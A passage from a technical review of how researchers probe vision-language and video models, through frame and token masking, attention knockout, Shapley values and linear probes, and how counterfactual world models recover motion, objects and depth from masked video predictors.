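Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, kept all the visual tokens but used attention knockout to stop the text from attending to some of them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the 90% of visual tokens with the weakest attention links to the text changed performance little. Blocking the 10% with the strongest links cut performance by more than half on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures. The blocked tokens could still pass information to other visual tokens, so the small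 effect of blocking 90% of them does not mean that those parts of the picture were irrelevant.

Blocking some tokens even corrected wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tried several masks on each picture and counted a question as correct if any of them led to the right answer. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, this raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.6%. Trying several masks would raise the score even if their effects were random, so the gain is an upper limit on what choosing the best of these masks could achieve. The corrected answers also mean that a region can affect an answer by distracting the model, and a probe that records only the size of the change would count that region as useful evidence.

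## Hiding frames, tokens and attention paths in video-language models

Masking a region of an image can hide most of what the image shows of an object. A masking test on video has to account for evidence that repeats, because the same object usually appears in many frames, and for evidence that no single frame contains, such as which way the object moves.

Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, describe how a video-language model prepares its input. It takes $T$ frames of $H$ by $W$ pixels and cuts each frame into square patches $p$ pixels wide, which gives

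$$N_v = T \times \frac{H}{p} \times \frac{W}{p}$$

patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into video tokens, and the model puts these in front of the words of the question to form one sequence. The model that Kim and colleagues study most closely uses 8 frames with 144 tokens each, so the question follows 1,152 video tokens.

The language model processes this sequence from left to right. Video tokens can attend to earlier frames but not to the question, so their activations are the same whatever the user asks. Information from the video affects the answer only if later positions attend to the video tokens.

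Researchers can blank a frame before the encoder processes it, replace tokens after the encoder, or leave every token in place and block attention between chosen positions.

### Scoring an answer instead of a restored part

All three kinds of test measure the probability of an answer or the share of correct answers. An answer depends on the question and the whole input at once. When a model reconstructs a hidden patch, however, that patch has its own correct value, so an error shows that the model could not predict it.

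Whether a frame matters can depend on the question. In the clip of a hand pushing a cup across a table, nearly every frame shows the answer to "What is the hand pushing?", so hiding one has no effect, as with the copied bits in the earlier example. If the question is "Which way does the cup move?", the model has to compare two frames, and either one alone is useless, as in the XOR example.

A mask may also have no effect because the model relied on its language prior, or it may raise the score because the hidden part was distracting. These problems don't arise in the same form when a video predictor has to restore hidden patches.

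### How much each frame contributes

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) estimated a Shapley value for every frame and every word in multiple-choice questions about videos. They hid a frame by setting its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with a space. The score was the model's logit for the letter of the correct option. They estimated the values from 5,000 sampled combinations of visible and hidden frames and words. They tested six models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets.

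To compare the video with the text, they added up the absolute Shapley values within each part of the input. With $\phi_i$ for the value of input $i$ and $V$ for the set of frames, the video's share is

$$\text{MC}_V = \frac{\sum_{i \in V} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

and the shares of the question and the answer options follow in the same way. The table gives the results for the four newer models on EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute videos filmed from a first-person view.

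| Model | Frames used | Video | Question | Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 18% | 71% | 56% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 15% | 70% | 72% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 13% | 75% | 48% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 56% | 70% |

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models under-use video. They also find that the average value of a frame is much lower than that of a word, especially in models that take many frames. In VideoLLaMA3, the average values of a frame, a question word and an option word are in the ratio 14:40:46.

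The low value of single frames is weak evidence that the model neglects the video, because Shapley values divide credit among near-identical frames. If 180 frames all showed the same decisive object, each would receive little credit even if the model relied entirely on the video.

The shares have other weaknesses. Because they use absolute values, random errors in the estimates count as contributions instead of cancelling out. This inflates the share of the part of the input with the most elements, which for VideoLLaMA3 is the video. The answer options also have a large share partly because of the multiple-choice format, since without them the model has only bare letters to choose from.

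Hiding a whole part of the input is cruder but easier to interpret. These are the results for VideoLLaMA3:

| Accuracy | EgoSchema | HD-EPIC | MVBench | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 70% | 35% | 65% | 48% |
| No video | 44% | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| No question | 64% | 28% | 57% | 40% |
| No options | 22% | 12% | 25% | 30% |

Without the video, the model scores close to the 29% expected from guessing on MVBench. On EgoSchema it gets 44% right, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing, so the text alone rules out many wrong options. Removing the question affects accuracy less than removing the video on three of the four datasets. LLaVA-Video's accuracy on EgoSchema rose from 72% to 76% without the question, a difference of only two questions. Pollard and Wray suggest that the models often just pick the option that best matches the video.

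They then added wrong options taken from other questions to make the questions harder to answer from text. Adding options does not reliably make a benchmark a better test of video. On EgoSchema, hiding the video from VideoLLaMA3 lowered accuracy by 26 points with the original options, 58 with five extra options and 40 with ten. On LVBench, the loss was 20 points with the original options, 3 with five extra options and 15 with ten.

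### Frames whose removal raises accuracy

A frame with a negative Shapley value lowers the correct answer's score on average. Pollard and Wray masked all such frames and ran VideoLLaMA3 again.

| | EgoSchema | HD-EPIC | MVBench | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames masked, on average | 35% | 39% | 28% | 40% |
| Accuracy before | 70% | 35% | 65% | 48% |
| Accuracy after | 82% | 50% | 72% | 60% |

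They infer that more than a third of the frames must be removed for the model to make the best use of a video, and that better frame selection could help. But they used the correct answer to choose the frames. As with the picture masks that Liu and colleagues tried, choosing this way raises the score even if the masks have random effects, so the gain is only a rough ceiling on what frame selection could achieve. The comparison also lacks a control that masks the same number of randomly chosen frames, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from having fewer frames.

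Pollard and Wray also had Gemini, Google's model, rank the frames by their importance to each question. Its rankings were almost unrelated to those based on the size of the Shapley values. In one case, the answer was the jack of spades, and the sampled frame that showed the card had a value close to zero. They take this as evidence that irrelevant frames guide the models. The evidence is suggestive, but Gemini's ranking is only another model's output, and small errors can change the order of 180 nearly equal values.

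### Spreading one picture over several frames

Blanking whole frames cannot show whether a model combines evidence from different frames, because a single remaining frame may be enough. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) designed a mask that makes every individual frame insufficient. They cut each frame into 128 vertical strips and replaced the frame with four copies, each showing a different set of 24 strips on a black background. A person watching the resulting video can usually follow the scene.

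They applied the mask to videos from NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday actions, and measured how many correct answers survived:

$$\text{TBSR} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly both before and after masking}}{\text{questions answered correctly before masking}}$$

The table covers 196 questions about the order and timing of events. TBSR stands for temporal binding success rate. The test was run once with the ordinary options and once with "Cannot determine from the video" added.

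| | Accuracy after masking, forced choice | TBSR, forced choice | Accuracy after masking, may decline | TBSR, may decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | not reported | not reported | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 51% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31% | 61% | 19% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6% | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

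People do far better than the models, but the size of the gap depends on the answer format. Gemini kept half of its correct answers when it had to choose an option and a ninth when it could decline. Sethuraman and colleagues prefer the format that allows declining because it excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes cases in which a model had some evidence and declined because the video looked strange.

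The three smaller models scored 2% to 6% on the forced-choice questions. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so a lack of information alone doesn't explain their results. They may have refused to choose or answered in a form that the scoring did not accept. Either would be a response to unfamiliar input, and would be weak evidence about whether the models can combine frames.

The mask also hides a quarter of every original frame, because the four copies show 24 strips each, or 96 of the 128. The next frames show the missing strips, but the scene may have changed by then. The test also multiplies the number of frames by four, while the Qwen and LLaVA models accept only 64. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge this as a confound.

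To deal with these objections, they cut still pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another in four frames or together as a grid. They chose pictures in which no single quarter was enough on its own, such as a picture with a word written across the centre. Gemini scored 40 out of 100 with separate frames and 76 with the grid. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4 and 48, and humans scored 84 and 96. Four frames fit within every model's limit, so the number of frames cannot explain this gap.

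Unfamiliar input might still explain the difference. The grid puts the picture back together, so it resembles the models' training data, while a video of isolated quarters does not. A better control would make both versions equally unfamiliar, perhaps by showing the quarters side by side in the wrong positions.

### Blanking the whole video

The simplest frame mask hides every frame and leaves the model with only its language prior. Sethuraman and colleagues showed models ten seconds of black frames, asked about the steps of a recipe, and included the option that the video did not contain the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option 9.3% of the time and GPT-5-nano 56.8%. Most models instead named a step plausible in a normal recipe.

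They also measured how the video affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B's whole prediction for the next word, which is more sensitive than counting changed answers. With a neutral question, the divergence between the predictions for the real video and a blank one was 4.27. With a leading question, it fell to 0.48. When random noise replaced the video instead, the same change in wording reduced the divergence from 1.98 to 0.10. So the same mask can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how the question is worded. A researcher who used only leading questions might conclude that the model cannot process video.

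### Replacing the tokens of an object

In *CIRCUITPROBE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) masked video tokens after the encoder to find where a model stores information about an object. They used questions from STAR, a benchmark about people handling everyday objects, and human-drawn boxes that mark the object in each key frame. They replaced every token whose patch lay fully inside the box with an average token computed from 10,000 photographs. An average token should be closer to the language model's usual input than a vector of zeros.

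For comparison, they replaced randomly chosen tokens. They also widened the object's area by one or two tokens on each side, since the encoder may spread information about an object into the tokens around it. The table shows how many answers remained correct in two models trained on video. Open questions ask for the name of an object, and closed ones ask for "yes" or "no".

| Tokens replaced (average number) | LLaVA-NeXT, open | LLaVA-NeXT, closed | LLaVA-OneVision, open | LLaVA-OneVision, closed |
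|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random (900) | 89.3% | 98.4% | 90.4% | 97.1% |
| Object (354) | 17.3% | 62.3% | 60.8% | 78.8% |
| Object and two tokens around it (634) | 7.4% | 44.9% | 51.7% | 63.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that information about an object stays at the object's own positions. This result is much less surprising than it looks, because they kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the full video and incorrectly once they masked the critical object. The first condition accounts for the 100% baseline, and the second selects questions for the effect that the experiment then measures.

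Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, and masking the object makes it fail on 200. Accuracy falls by 20% over all 1,000 questions, but by 100% over the 200 that pass the filter. The filter discards the 800 questions that the model could still answer using information about the object from its surroundings, such as naming a toothbrush because the person is standing at a bathroom sink.

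The filter does not determine every number in the table. Repeating its mask on the same model would have given zero accuracy, yet LLaVA-OneVision still answered 60.8% of the open questions correctly, so the two masks must have differed in some way. The comparison with random tokens also has some value, because the filter did not require the model to answer correctly after losing 900 random tokens. However, random tokens are scattered, so their neighbours still show much the same thing. The object's tokens form a block, and replacing them removes all the copies in that part of the frame. Replacing a block of background of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

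The experiment supports the claim that when a model needs to see an object to answer, the tokens at that object's position supply most of the information. It does not show how often models need to see the object.

### Putting a word where the object was

Zhang and colleagues next replaced the object's tokens with the embedding of its name. For a towel, the language model received the word "towel" at every position where the towel had been. In one model, accuracy on open questions recovered from 17.3% to 82.9%, and inserting the wrong word lowered performance. They conclude that the model reasons with concepts close to language.

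Open questions of this kind ask which object a person used, so the inserted word is the answer. A model that only repeated a word appearing hundreds of times in its input would also recover, and would also fail when the word was wrong. This objection applies less to closed questions. A stronger test would ask a question whose answer depends on the object but doesn't name it, such as what the person could do with it next.

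### Changing the order of frames

Masking removes content. Zhang and colleagues also kept all the content and changed its order, using only questions that each model had answered correctly.

| Accuracy | Two neighbouring parts swapped | Frames shuffled | Frames reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 97.0% | 79.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.6% | 89.1% | 79.4% |

The models are sensitive to order, since the frames themselves did not change, but it is less clear whether they understand it. Reversing a video can change the correct answer: if a person opened a bag and then picked up a cup, the reversed clip shows the cup first. A model that followed the order of events perfectly would then be marked wrong under the original answer key. This may be why reversal lowers scores more than shuffling, which leaves no clear order to follow. Zhang and colleagues instead read the large drop as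 a sign that the models favour recent frames and do not represent changes as such. The scores fit both explanations. Marking the reversed clips against their own correct answers would help to distinguish between them.

### Attention knockout, step by step

Blanking a frame or token removes its information everywhere. Attention knockout removes one route and leaves the others open, so it can show where in the network the information moves. At each layer, a position forms a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it attends to. The weights come from the formula

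$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

where $QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$ scores how relevant each position is to each other one. The matrix $M$ normally contains zeros for permitted connections and $-\infty$ for connections to later positions. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly 0.

Kim and colleagues use the procedure as follows.

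1. Run the model on the video and question, and record the probability $p_{\text{base}}$ of its top answer.
2. Choose a set of source positions, such as the earlier frames, and a set of target positions, such as the later frames.
3. Choose nine neighbouring layers and set $M$ to $-\infty$ there for every connection from a target to a source.
4. Run the model again and record the probability $p_{\text{knockout}}$ of the same answer.
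5. Calculate the relative change and repeat with the next group of layers.

The relative change is

$$\frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}} \times 100$$

so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −25%. If the loss is large only when the blocked layers lie in the middle of the network, the information probably moves between those positions there.

The block covers nine layers because information can bypass a narrower one. Each position carries its vector forward from layer to layer, so a frame that doesn't receive some information at layer 10 may still receive it at layer 12. However, the wider block locates a transfer only to within several layers. Knockout also has its own form of missingness bias, because the attention weights still have to add up to 1. The target therefore attends more strongly to the remaining positions, and its vector may become unlike any the model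 normally computes.

### Where temporal information forms

Kim and colleagues further trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model trained on images, on questions about videos. They tested both versions on five tasks from TVBench, a benchmark built so that a single still scene gives little help. As in the token experiments, they used only questions that the model answered correctly.

Stopping each frame from attending to earlier frames hurt the video-trained model most in the early and middle layers. The image-trained version showed no such pattern on most tasks. Training on video therefore seems to have taught the model to exchange information between frames. The comparison between the two versions is the strongest part of the evidence, because general damage from the intervention should have affected both.

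They then blocked attention between frames in layers 1 to 16, half of the network. The last column below compares the loss with the loss expected if the model guessed at random, which is 50 points with two options and 75 with four.

| Task | Options | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of the loss expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell an action from its opposite | 2 | 24.1 | 48% |
| Say which action came first | 2 | 20.2 | 40% |
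| Say how the scene changed | 2 | 18.0 | 36% |
| Name the direction of movement | 4 | 44.8 | 60% |
| Count moving objects | 4 | 60.8 | 81% |

On the two-option tasks, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing. The frames could still exchange information in the later layers, and the words of the question could still attend to every frame, allowing a direct comparison. Performance dropped more on questions about movement. The model's free-text answers sometimes reversed the action, describing a sphere as moving left instead of right, or a person as sitting down instead of standing up.

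Kim and colleagues also traced how the information reaches the answer. Blocking attention from the question to the video did the most harm in the early and middle layers. Blocking attention from the last position, where the answer begins, to the question did the most harm in the middle and late layers. So the information appears to pass from frame to frame, then to the words of the question, then to the answer. As a check, they blocked the connections that seemed unimportant, 58% of the model's attention connections, and it performed about as well as before. This supports the claim that the remaining paths are sufficient, but it does not show that the model does not use the other paths when they are available.

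Zhang and colleagues place the important stage in later layers. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which word the model would predict at that point. Words for objects and actions became likely at the object's positions only in the middle and late layers. They then strengthened attention heads that draw on many frames. In Qwen2.5-VL, strengthening those in layers 20 to 25 raised accuracy on TempCompass, a benchmark of temporal questions, from 73.6% to 76.0% with 16 frames and from 74.6% to 75.4% with 32. In the image-trained LLaVA-OneVision, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.0 points. The gains are modest evidence because they are the best results from six groups of layers.

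The two accounts can be reconciled. Knockout shows when one position needs information from another, while the logit lens shows when an activation resembles a word that the model could output. Information about movement may pass between frames in early layers, in a form that the output layer cannot yet turn into "left" or "standing". Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the logit lens, with words for time and change appearing in the middle layers, after the exchange between frames had begun. They found words for objects and places much earlier than Zhang and colleagues did, but they used a different model and counted keywords across all video tokens.

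Knockout results also bear on the failure to combine masked frames. Sethuraman and colleagues found no attention between different pairs of frames at any of the 32 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vision encoder, and they regard this as the bottleneck. They also found, however, that the language model attends to all the frames, and Kim and colleagues show that a language model can learn to use such attention. The missing attention in the encoder may explain why the model could not join two halves of a thin line in Sethuraman and colleagues' tests, while still allowing it to follow a moving object.

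### Information that the answer does not show

A wrong answer does not show whether the model lacked the information or had it and did not use it. This limits every test scored on answers, whether it masks frames, tokens or attention. Sethuraman and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One set of probes was trained to distinguish videos played forward from videos played in reverse, and another to classify whether the camera was panning left or right or zooming in or out.

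| Source of activations | Forward or reversed (chance 50%) | Camera movement (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| Connector | 71.3% | 37.8% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% | 36.1% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% | 37.4% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% | 32.8% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% | 34.2% |

In its answers, the model identified the camera movement correctly 15.3% of the time, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options, and detected only 2.9% of temporal anomalies such as shuffled frames and sudden cuts. From the trained probes, Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that the model hardly encodes camera movement, whereas it encodes the direction of time but later overrides that information with expectations about how events normally unfold.

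The probe results have other possible explanations. The probes on the vision encoder received features from every frame in order, so the probes themselves could compare early frames with late ones. For camera movement, the researchers first averaged the features over each frame. A zoom is a pattern of movement across different parts of the frame, and averaging may have removed that pattern before the features reached the probe.

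The drop between layers 9 and 18 is more informative, because the probes there all used the same kind of input, the activation of the last video token. But the information might also be elsewhere. If Qwen2.5-VL works like the model that Kim and colleagues studied, the direction of time may have passed to the words of the question by layer 18, and the video token would no longer have to carry it. Fitting the same probe to the question's activations would test this. If the probe could still distinguish forward from reversed clips while the model described a reversed clip as running forward, the information would have to be lost between the question and the answer.

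## Recovering motion, objects and depth from masked video predictors

A video-language model outputs words, so testing how it represents motion requires either a question or a trained probe. A masked video predictor outputs a picture, so a researcher can make a small change to its input and see where the picture changes, without a question or labels. Bear and colleagues developed this idea in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, where "counterfactual" refers to the altered input, which shows something that never happened.

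### Why the mask is uneven

Counterfactual world modelling (CWM) replaces VideoMAE's tube masking with an uneven mask. The predictor $\Psi$ receives one whole frame $x_1$ and a small set $z$ of patches from a frame $x_2$ a fraction of a second later. It fills in the rest of the second frame,

$$\hat{x}_2 = \Psi(x_1, z)$$

and training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{x}_2$ and the true frame.

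Over such a short time, most of the second frame consists of pieces of the first in slightly different places. The first frame shows what the scene looks like, and the visible patches of the second show how things have moved. If a patch of a cup's rim appears slightly further to the right, the rest of the cup has probably moved right too. To predict well, the model has to infer the movement from a few patches and apply it to whole objects.

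Researchers can control the prediction by choosing which patches of the second frame to reveal. Bear and colleagues did this one patch at a time with a clip of a horse and rider. The first patch was enough to determine how the camera panned, the second placed the horse and rider, and later ones adjusted the legs. The horse's appearance hardly changed, except that it became less blurred. A model trained with an even mask needs to see about 10% of an image before its completions become plausible, so it is hard to steer with one or two patches.

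Bear and colleagues revealed about 1% of the second frame. *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) revealed 10%, as do most later models in this family. On a test of whether two objects are about to touch, the model trained with 10% visible scored 75.4%, compared with 72.5% for the one trained with 1%.

### Motion: following a mark

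Optical flow is the displacement of each point between two frames. To measure it at a point $p$, a researcher proceeds as follows.

1. Choose some patches of the second frame to leave visible, and have the model predict the rest.
2. Add a small coloured mark $\delta_p$ to the first frame at $p$, and run the model again with the same visible patches.
3. Subtract one prediction from the other and find the position $q$ where they differ most.
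4. Take the displacement from $p$ to $q$ as the flow.

In symbols,

$$\text{flow}(p) = \arg\max_{q}\,\big|\Psi(x_1 + \delta_p, z) - \Psi(x_1, z)\big|_q - p$$

The following brightness values are invented. A cup two cells wide (brightness 5) stands on a dark table (0), and the mark adds 3 to the cup's left cell:

$$x_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\5&5&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix} \qquad x_1 + \delta_p = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\8&5&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

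The cup then moves one cell to the right. Two cells of the second frame are visible, the third and fourth of the middle row, with values 5 and 0. They place the cup's right edge in the third column, and the model predicts

$$\Psi(x_1, z) = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&5&5&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix} \qquad \Psi(x_1 + \delta_p, z) = \begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&7&5&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The predictions differ only in the second column of the middle row. The mark started in the first column, so the flow is one cell to the right. The mark has faded from 3 to 2, but the flow depends only on its position. Without the mark, the two halves of the cup look identical, so brightness alone could not show which half had moved to the second column.

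In this example, the test would fail for a mark on the cup's right half. The mark should reappear in the third column, but that cell is visible, so the model doesn't predict it and the mark disappears. The mark would also disappear if another object had moved in front of that part of the cup. To tell these cases apart, the researcher repeats the test with different cells visible. If the mark reappears in some of the tests, averaging their results gives the flow. If it never reappears, the point is probably occluded in the second frame.

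A mark that is too strong may look like a foreign object instead of part of the surface, and one that is too faint may have no detectable effect on the prediction. Bear and colleagues therefore also use the derivative of $\Psi$, which is the ratio of the response to the mark's strength as that strength approaches zero. They can compute it for every point in parallel.

### Objects: moving one patch

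Bear and colleagues define an object as physical stuff that moves together, following the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on how infants group what they see. This definition leads to a test that needs only a still image:

1. Create a second frame that is blank except for one patch of the image, shifted slightly.
2. Have the model fill in the rest.
3. Measure the flow between the original image and the prediction.
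4. Group the pixels that moved into one object.

Shifting a patch of a cup's handle should move the whole cup and leave the table in place. The model may instead treat the shift as camera movement and shift the entire scene, or move the saucer with the cup. Copying a patch of the table or saucer into the second frame at its original position can prevent this by holding it still. Combining several shifts in different directions also helps, because parts of one object should move together in all of them.

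Some of these difficulties grow as the model improves, so a bad segment can come from a model that predicts motion well. Cups do not move by themselves, so when a single patch of a cup is shifted, it is unclear whether a hand pushed the cup, the table moved, or something else happened. A model trained on squared error predicts a blurred average of these possibilities, which makes the flow estimate unreliable.

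### Depth: moving the camera

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift further across the picture than distant ones. To use this effect, Bear and colleagues trained a version of the predictor that also receives head-motion data, based on sensor recordings from first-person videos. The researcher gives it one image and a small sideways movement, with no patches of a second frame, and measures the flow between the image and the prediction. Relative depth is approximately

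$$\text{depth}(p) \propto \frac{1}{|\text{flow}(p)|}$$

If the cup shifts by 8 pixels and the wall by 2, the wall is about four times as far away as the cup. The 2023 paper illustrates the recovery of motion, objects and depth with pictures but reports no benchmark scores.

### The comparison with VideoMAE

Venkatesh and colleagues applied the same procedures to CWM and VideoMAE. They also retrained VideoMAE with CWM's patch size and number of frames, so that the two models differed mainly in the mask. Lower values are better in both columns.

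| Model | Realism of imagined motion (FID) | Flow error |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 213.4 | 56.3 |
| VideoMAE, retrained to match | 166.3 | 54.9 |
| CWM | 25.4 | 46.8 |

The difference between CWM and VideoMAE is very large for imagined motion and much smaller for flow. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, so it measures realism rather than whether the right object moved, but VideoMAE's pictures were also too blurred for Venkatesh and colleagues to extract any segments. VideoMAE was at a disadvantage because the input was one full frame and a few patches of another, which CWM was trained on and VideoMAE was not.

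For objects, Venkatesh and colleagues tested CWM on COCO, a large set of photographs with labelled outlines. Its average precision was 8.2, compared with 8.4 for CutLER, a leading method that also needs no labelled outlines, and 4.3 for FreeSOLO, an older one. CWM's score depends partly on other tools. To save time, the researchers measured flow with RAFT, a separate network trained on labelled synthetic videos. They used CutLER's technique to decide where to place the shifted patches, then trained a detector on the resulting segments. COCO's outlines also don't always match what moves together. The score shows that the segments are useful, but it is a poor measure of how much the predictor has learned about objects.

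### Learning the mark

*Self-Supervised Learning of Motion Concepts by Optimizing Counterfactuals* (Stojanov, Wendt and colleagues, 2025) identifies the mark as the weak point of CWM. A red square on a horse's flank is unlike anything in the training videos, so the model may leave it behind when the horse moves, or drop it altogether. Black patches cause the same kind of problem in image classifiers.

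Their method, Opt-CWM, uses a small network to design a mark for each point. The network receives the predictor's activation at that point and outputs the size and colour of a soft-edged blob that should blend into the surface. It learns without motion labels:

1. The network designs marks for a sparse set of points.
2. The original predictor, which stays frozen, runs with and without each mark, and the difference gives an estimate of the flow.
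3. A second predictor receives the first frame and these flow estimates, but no patches of the second frame, and predicts the second frame.
4. The error in that prediction trains both the second predictor and the network that designs the marks.

The second predictor can place objects correctly only if the flow estimates are right, so better marks reduce its error. Training also requires a smooth substitute for picking the highest point of the difference image $\Delta$, because the position of a maximum gives no useful gradient. Stojanov and colleagues use a weighted average of all positions,

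$$\hat{q} = \sum_{q} q \cdot \text{softmax}(\Delta/\tau)_q$$

where a small $\tau$ concentrates the weight near the peak.

They tested the method on DAVIS, a set of real videos with human annotations from the point-tracking benchmark TAP-Vid. In each test, the method starts from the frame where a point first appears and must locate that point in every later frame, so the two frames may be far apart. The table gives the share of visible points located correctly, averaged over tolerances from 1 to 16 pixels. "Refined" means that the method used a higher resolution, averaged over three choices of visible patches, and zoomed in on the estimate twice.

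| Mark | Basic | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 26.3% | 36.3% |
| Green square | 32.7% | 47.4% |
| Learned | 34.3% | 58.6% |

Changing the square from red to green adds 6 to 11 points with the same predictor and videos. A low score with one hand-made mark is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned about motion. The table also shows that Opt-CWM's result depends on refinement as well as learned marks. In the basic setting, learned marks barely beat green squares, and their advantage becomes large only with refinement. With ten choices of visible patches and four rounds of zooming, the score reaches 64.8%.

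Stojanov and colleagues also extracted flow from predictors trained with even masks. At the lower resolution, CWM's uneven mask gave 52.8%, hiding a random 75% of both frames gave up to 47.5%, and tube masks like VideoMAE's gave between 32.1% and 39.6%. The uneven mask makes motion easier to extract, but predictors trained without it also contain usable motion information. VideoMAE therefore failed in the earlier comparison partly because of the read-out method.

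Learned marks are partly open to the same objection as trained probes, because the result depends on parameters that were not in the original model. The objection is weaker here because the network never receives a correct flow value, and the mark still has to pass through the frozen predictor to reach its new position. Training the marks on a predictor with random weights, the control Wu and colleagues used for BERT, would show how much the added parameters can achieve alone.

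### Comparing distributions instead of pictures

Even with a learned mark, CWM's predictions are blurry when several futures are possible, because it outputs a single picture close to their average. The mark fades, and small differences appear in places it never reached. *Taming generative video models for zero-shot optical flow extraction* (Kim, Aw and colleagues, 2025) looks for a better predictor among generative models, which produce one of the possible futures instead of averaging them.

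Two well-known generative models, Stable Video Diffusion and Cosmos, did badly. Stable Video Diffusion generates each frame from a code for the whole scene, so a tiny mark can disappear or change the picture elsewhere. Cosmos fills in a frame from top left to bottom right, so the visible patches have to come from the top, where they reveal less about the movement. Cosmos mostly repeated the first frame. When given the entire second frame, it reproduced that frame without the mark.

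The model that worked was the 7-billion-parameter LRAS (Local Random Access Sequence). Like CWM, it encodes each patch separately and can take any subset of the second frame's patches as input. But CWM, a masked autoencoder, outputs pixel values for all hidden patches at once, while LRAS generates patches one after another, in any order, and computes a probability for each possible version of a patch.

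Kim and colleagues' method, KL-tracing, uses these probabilities directly. The researcher adds a small white dot to the first frame at the point to be tracked and runs the model with and without it. For each patch $(i,j)$ of the second frame, the researcher calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{ij}\,\|\,\tilde{P}_{ij})$ between the prediction without the dot, $P_{ij}$, and the prediction with it, $\tilde{P}_{ij}$. The patch with the largest divergence is the point's new position, and a low maximum means the point is occluded.

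Suppose a patch of blue wall has a 0.9 probability of being plain and a 0.1 probability of containing a dot, and adding the mark changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The most probable picture is a plain wall in both cases, so comparing pictures would probably show no difference. The divergence between the two distributions is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$, so comparing distributions does detect the mark. On a 3% subset of DAVIS, comparing distributions instead of pictures reduced LRAS's average error from 8.5 to 5.1 pixels. Stable Video Diffusion's error was 74.8 pixels, and Cosmos's was at least 35.4.

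The next table covers the whole DAVIS set. RAFT and SEA-RAFT were trained on labelled synthetic videos, while SMURF was trained without labels but built specifically for optical flow.

| Method | Average error (pixels) | Points located | Occlusion judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 25.3 | 54.4% | 66.4% |
| SEA-RAFT | 20.2 | 58.7% | 66.3% |
| SMURF | 27.3 | 44.2% | 59.2% |
| CWM, red square | 23.5 | 26.3% | 76.6% |
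| Opt-CWM | 8.7 | 64.8% | 80.9% |
| KL-tracing with LRAS | 11.2 | 65.2% | 74.6% |

Kim and colleagues do not include Opt-CWM in their comparison, so its scores come from Stojanov and colleagues. Both papers report the same figures for RAFT, SEA-RAFT and SMURF on this test, so their results should be comparable. KL-tracing locates slightly more points, while Opt-CWM has a smaller average error and identifies occlusion better. A much larger generative model with a simple white dot therefore performs about as well as a smaller masked autoencoder with learned marks.

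The long gaps between frames explain much of the lead over specialised flow networks. When Stojanov and colleagues fixed the gap at five frames, SEA-RAFT located 84.8% of points and Opt-CWM 83.2%. SEA-RAFT also located more points than either Opt-CWM or KL-tracing on Kubric, a synthetic dataset that resembles the supervised networks' training data.

Kim and colleagues show several cases in which appearance is misleading. In a clip of a Newton's cradle, both frames have four balls in the middle, but not the same four, so matching by appearance picks the wrong ball. In another clip, a globe turns in place and the point to follow lies in a featureless stretch of ocean. A third shows a windmill with identical blades. KL-tracing followed the point correctly in all of them, which suggests that LRAS has learned something about how such objects move. However, these are selected examples, so they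 don't show how often the method succeeds. KL-tracing also takes far more computation than RAFT.

### Extracting a structure and showing that the model uses it

These read-outs measure the model's own prediction, so they are better evidence than a trained probe that the model uses the information. If shifting a patch of the cup's handle moves the whole cup, the prediction depends on which pixels belong together. Flow read-outs provide similar evidence, since the predictor has to move the surface to its new position to move the mark with it.

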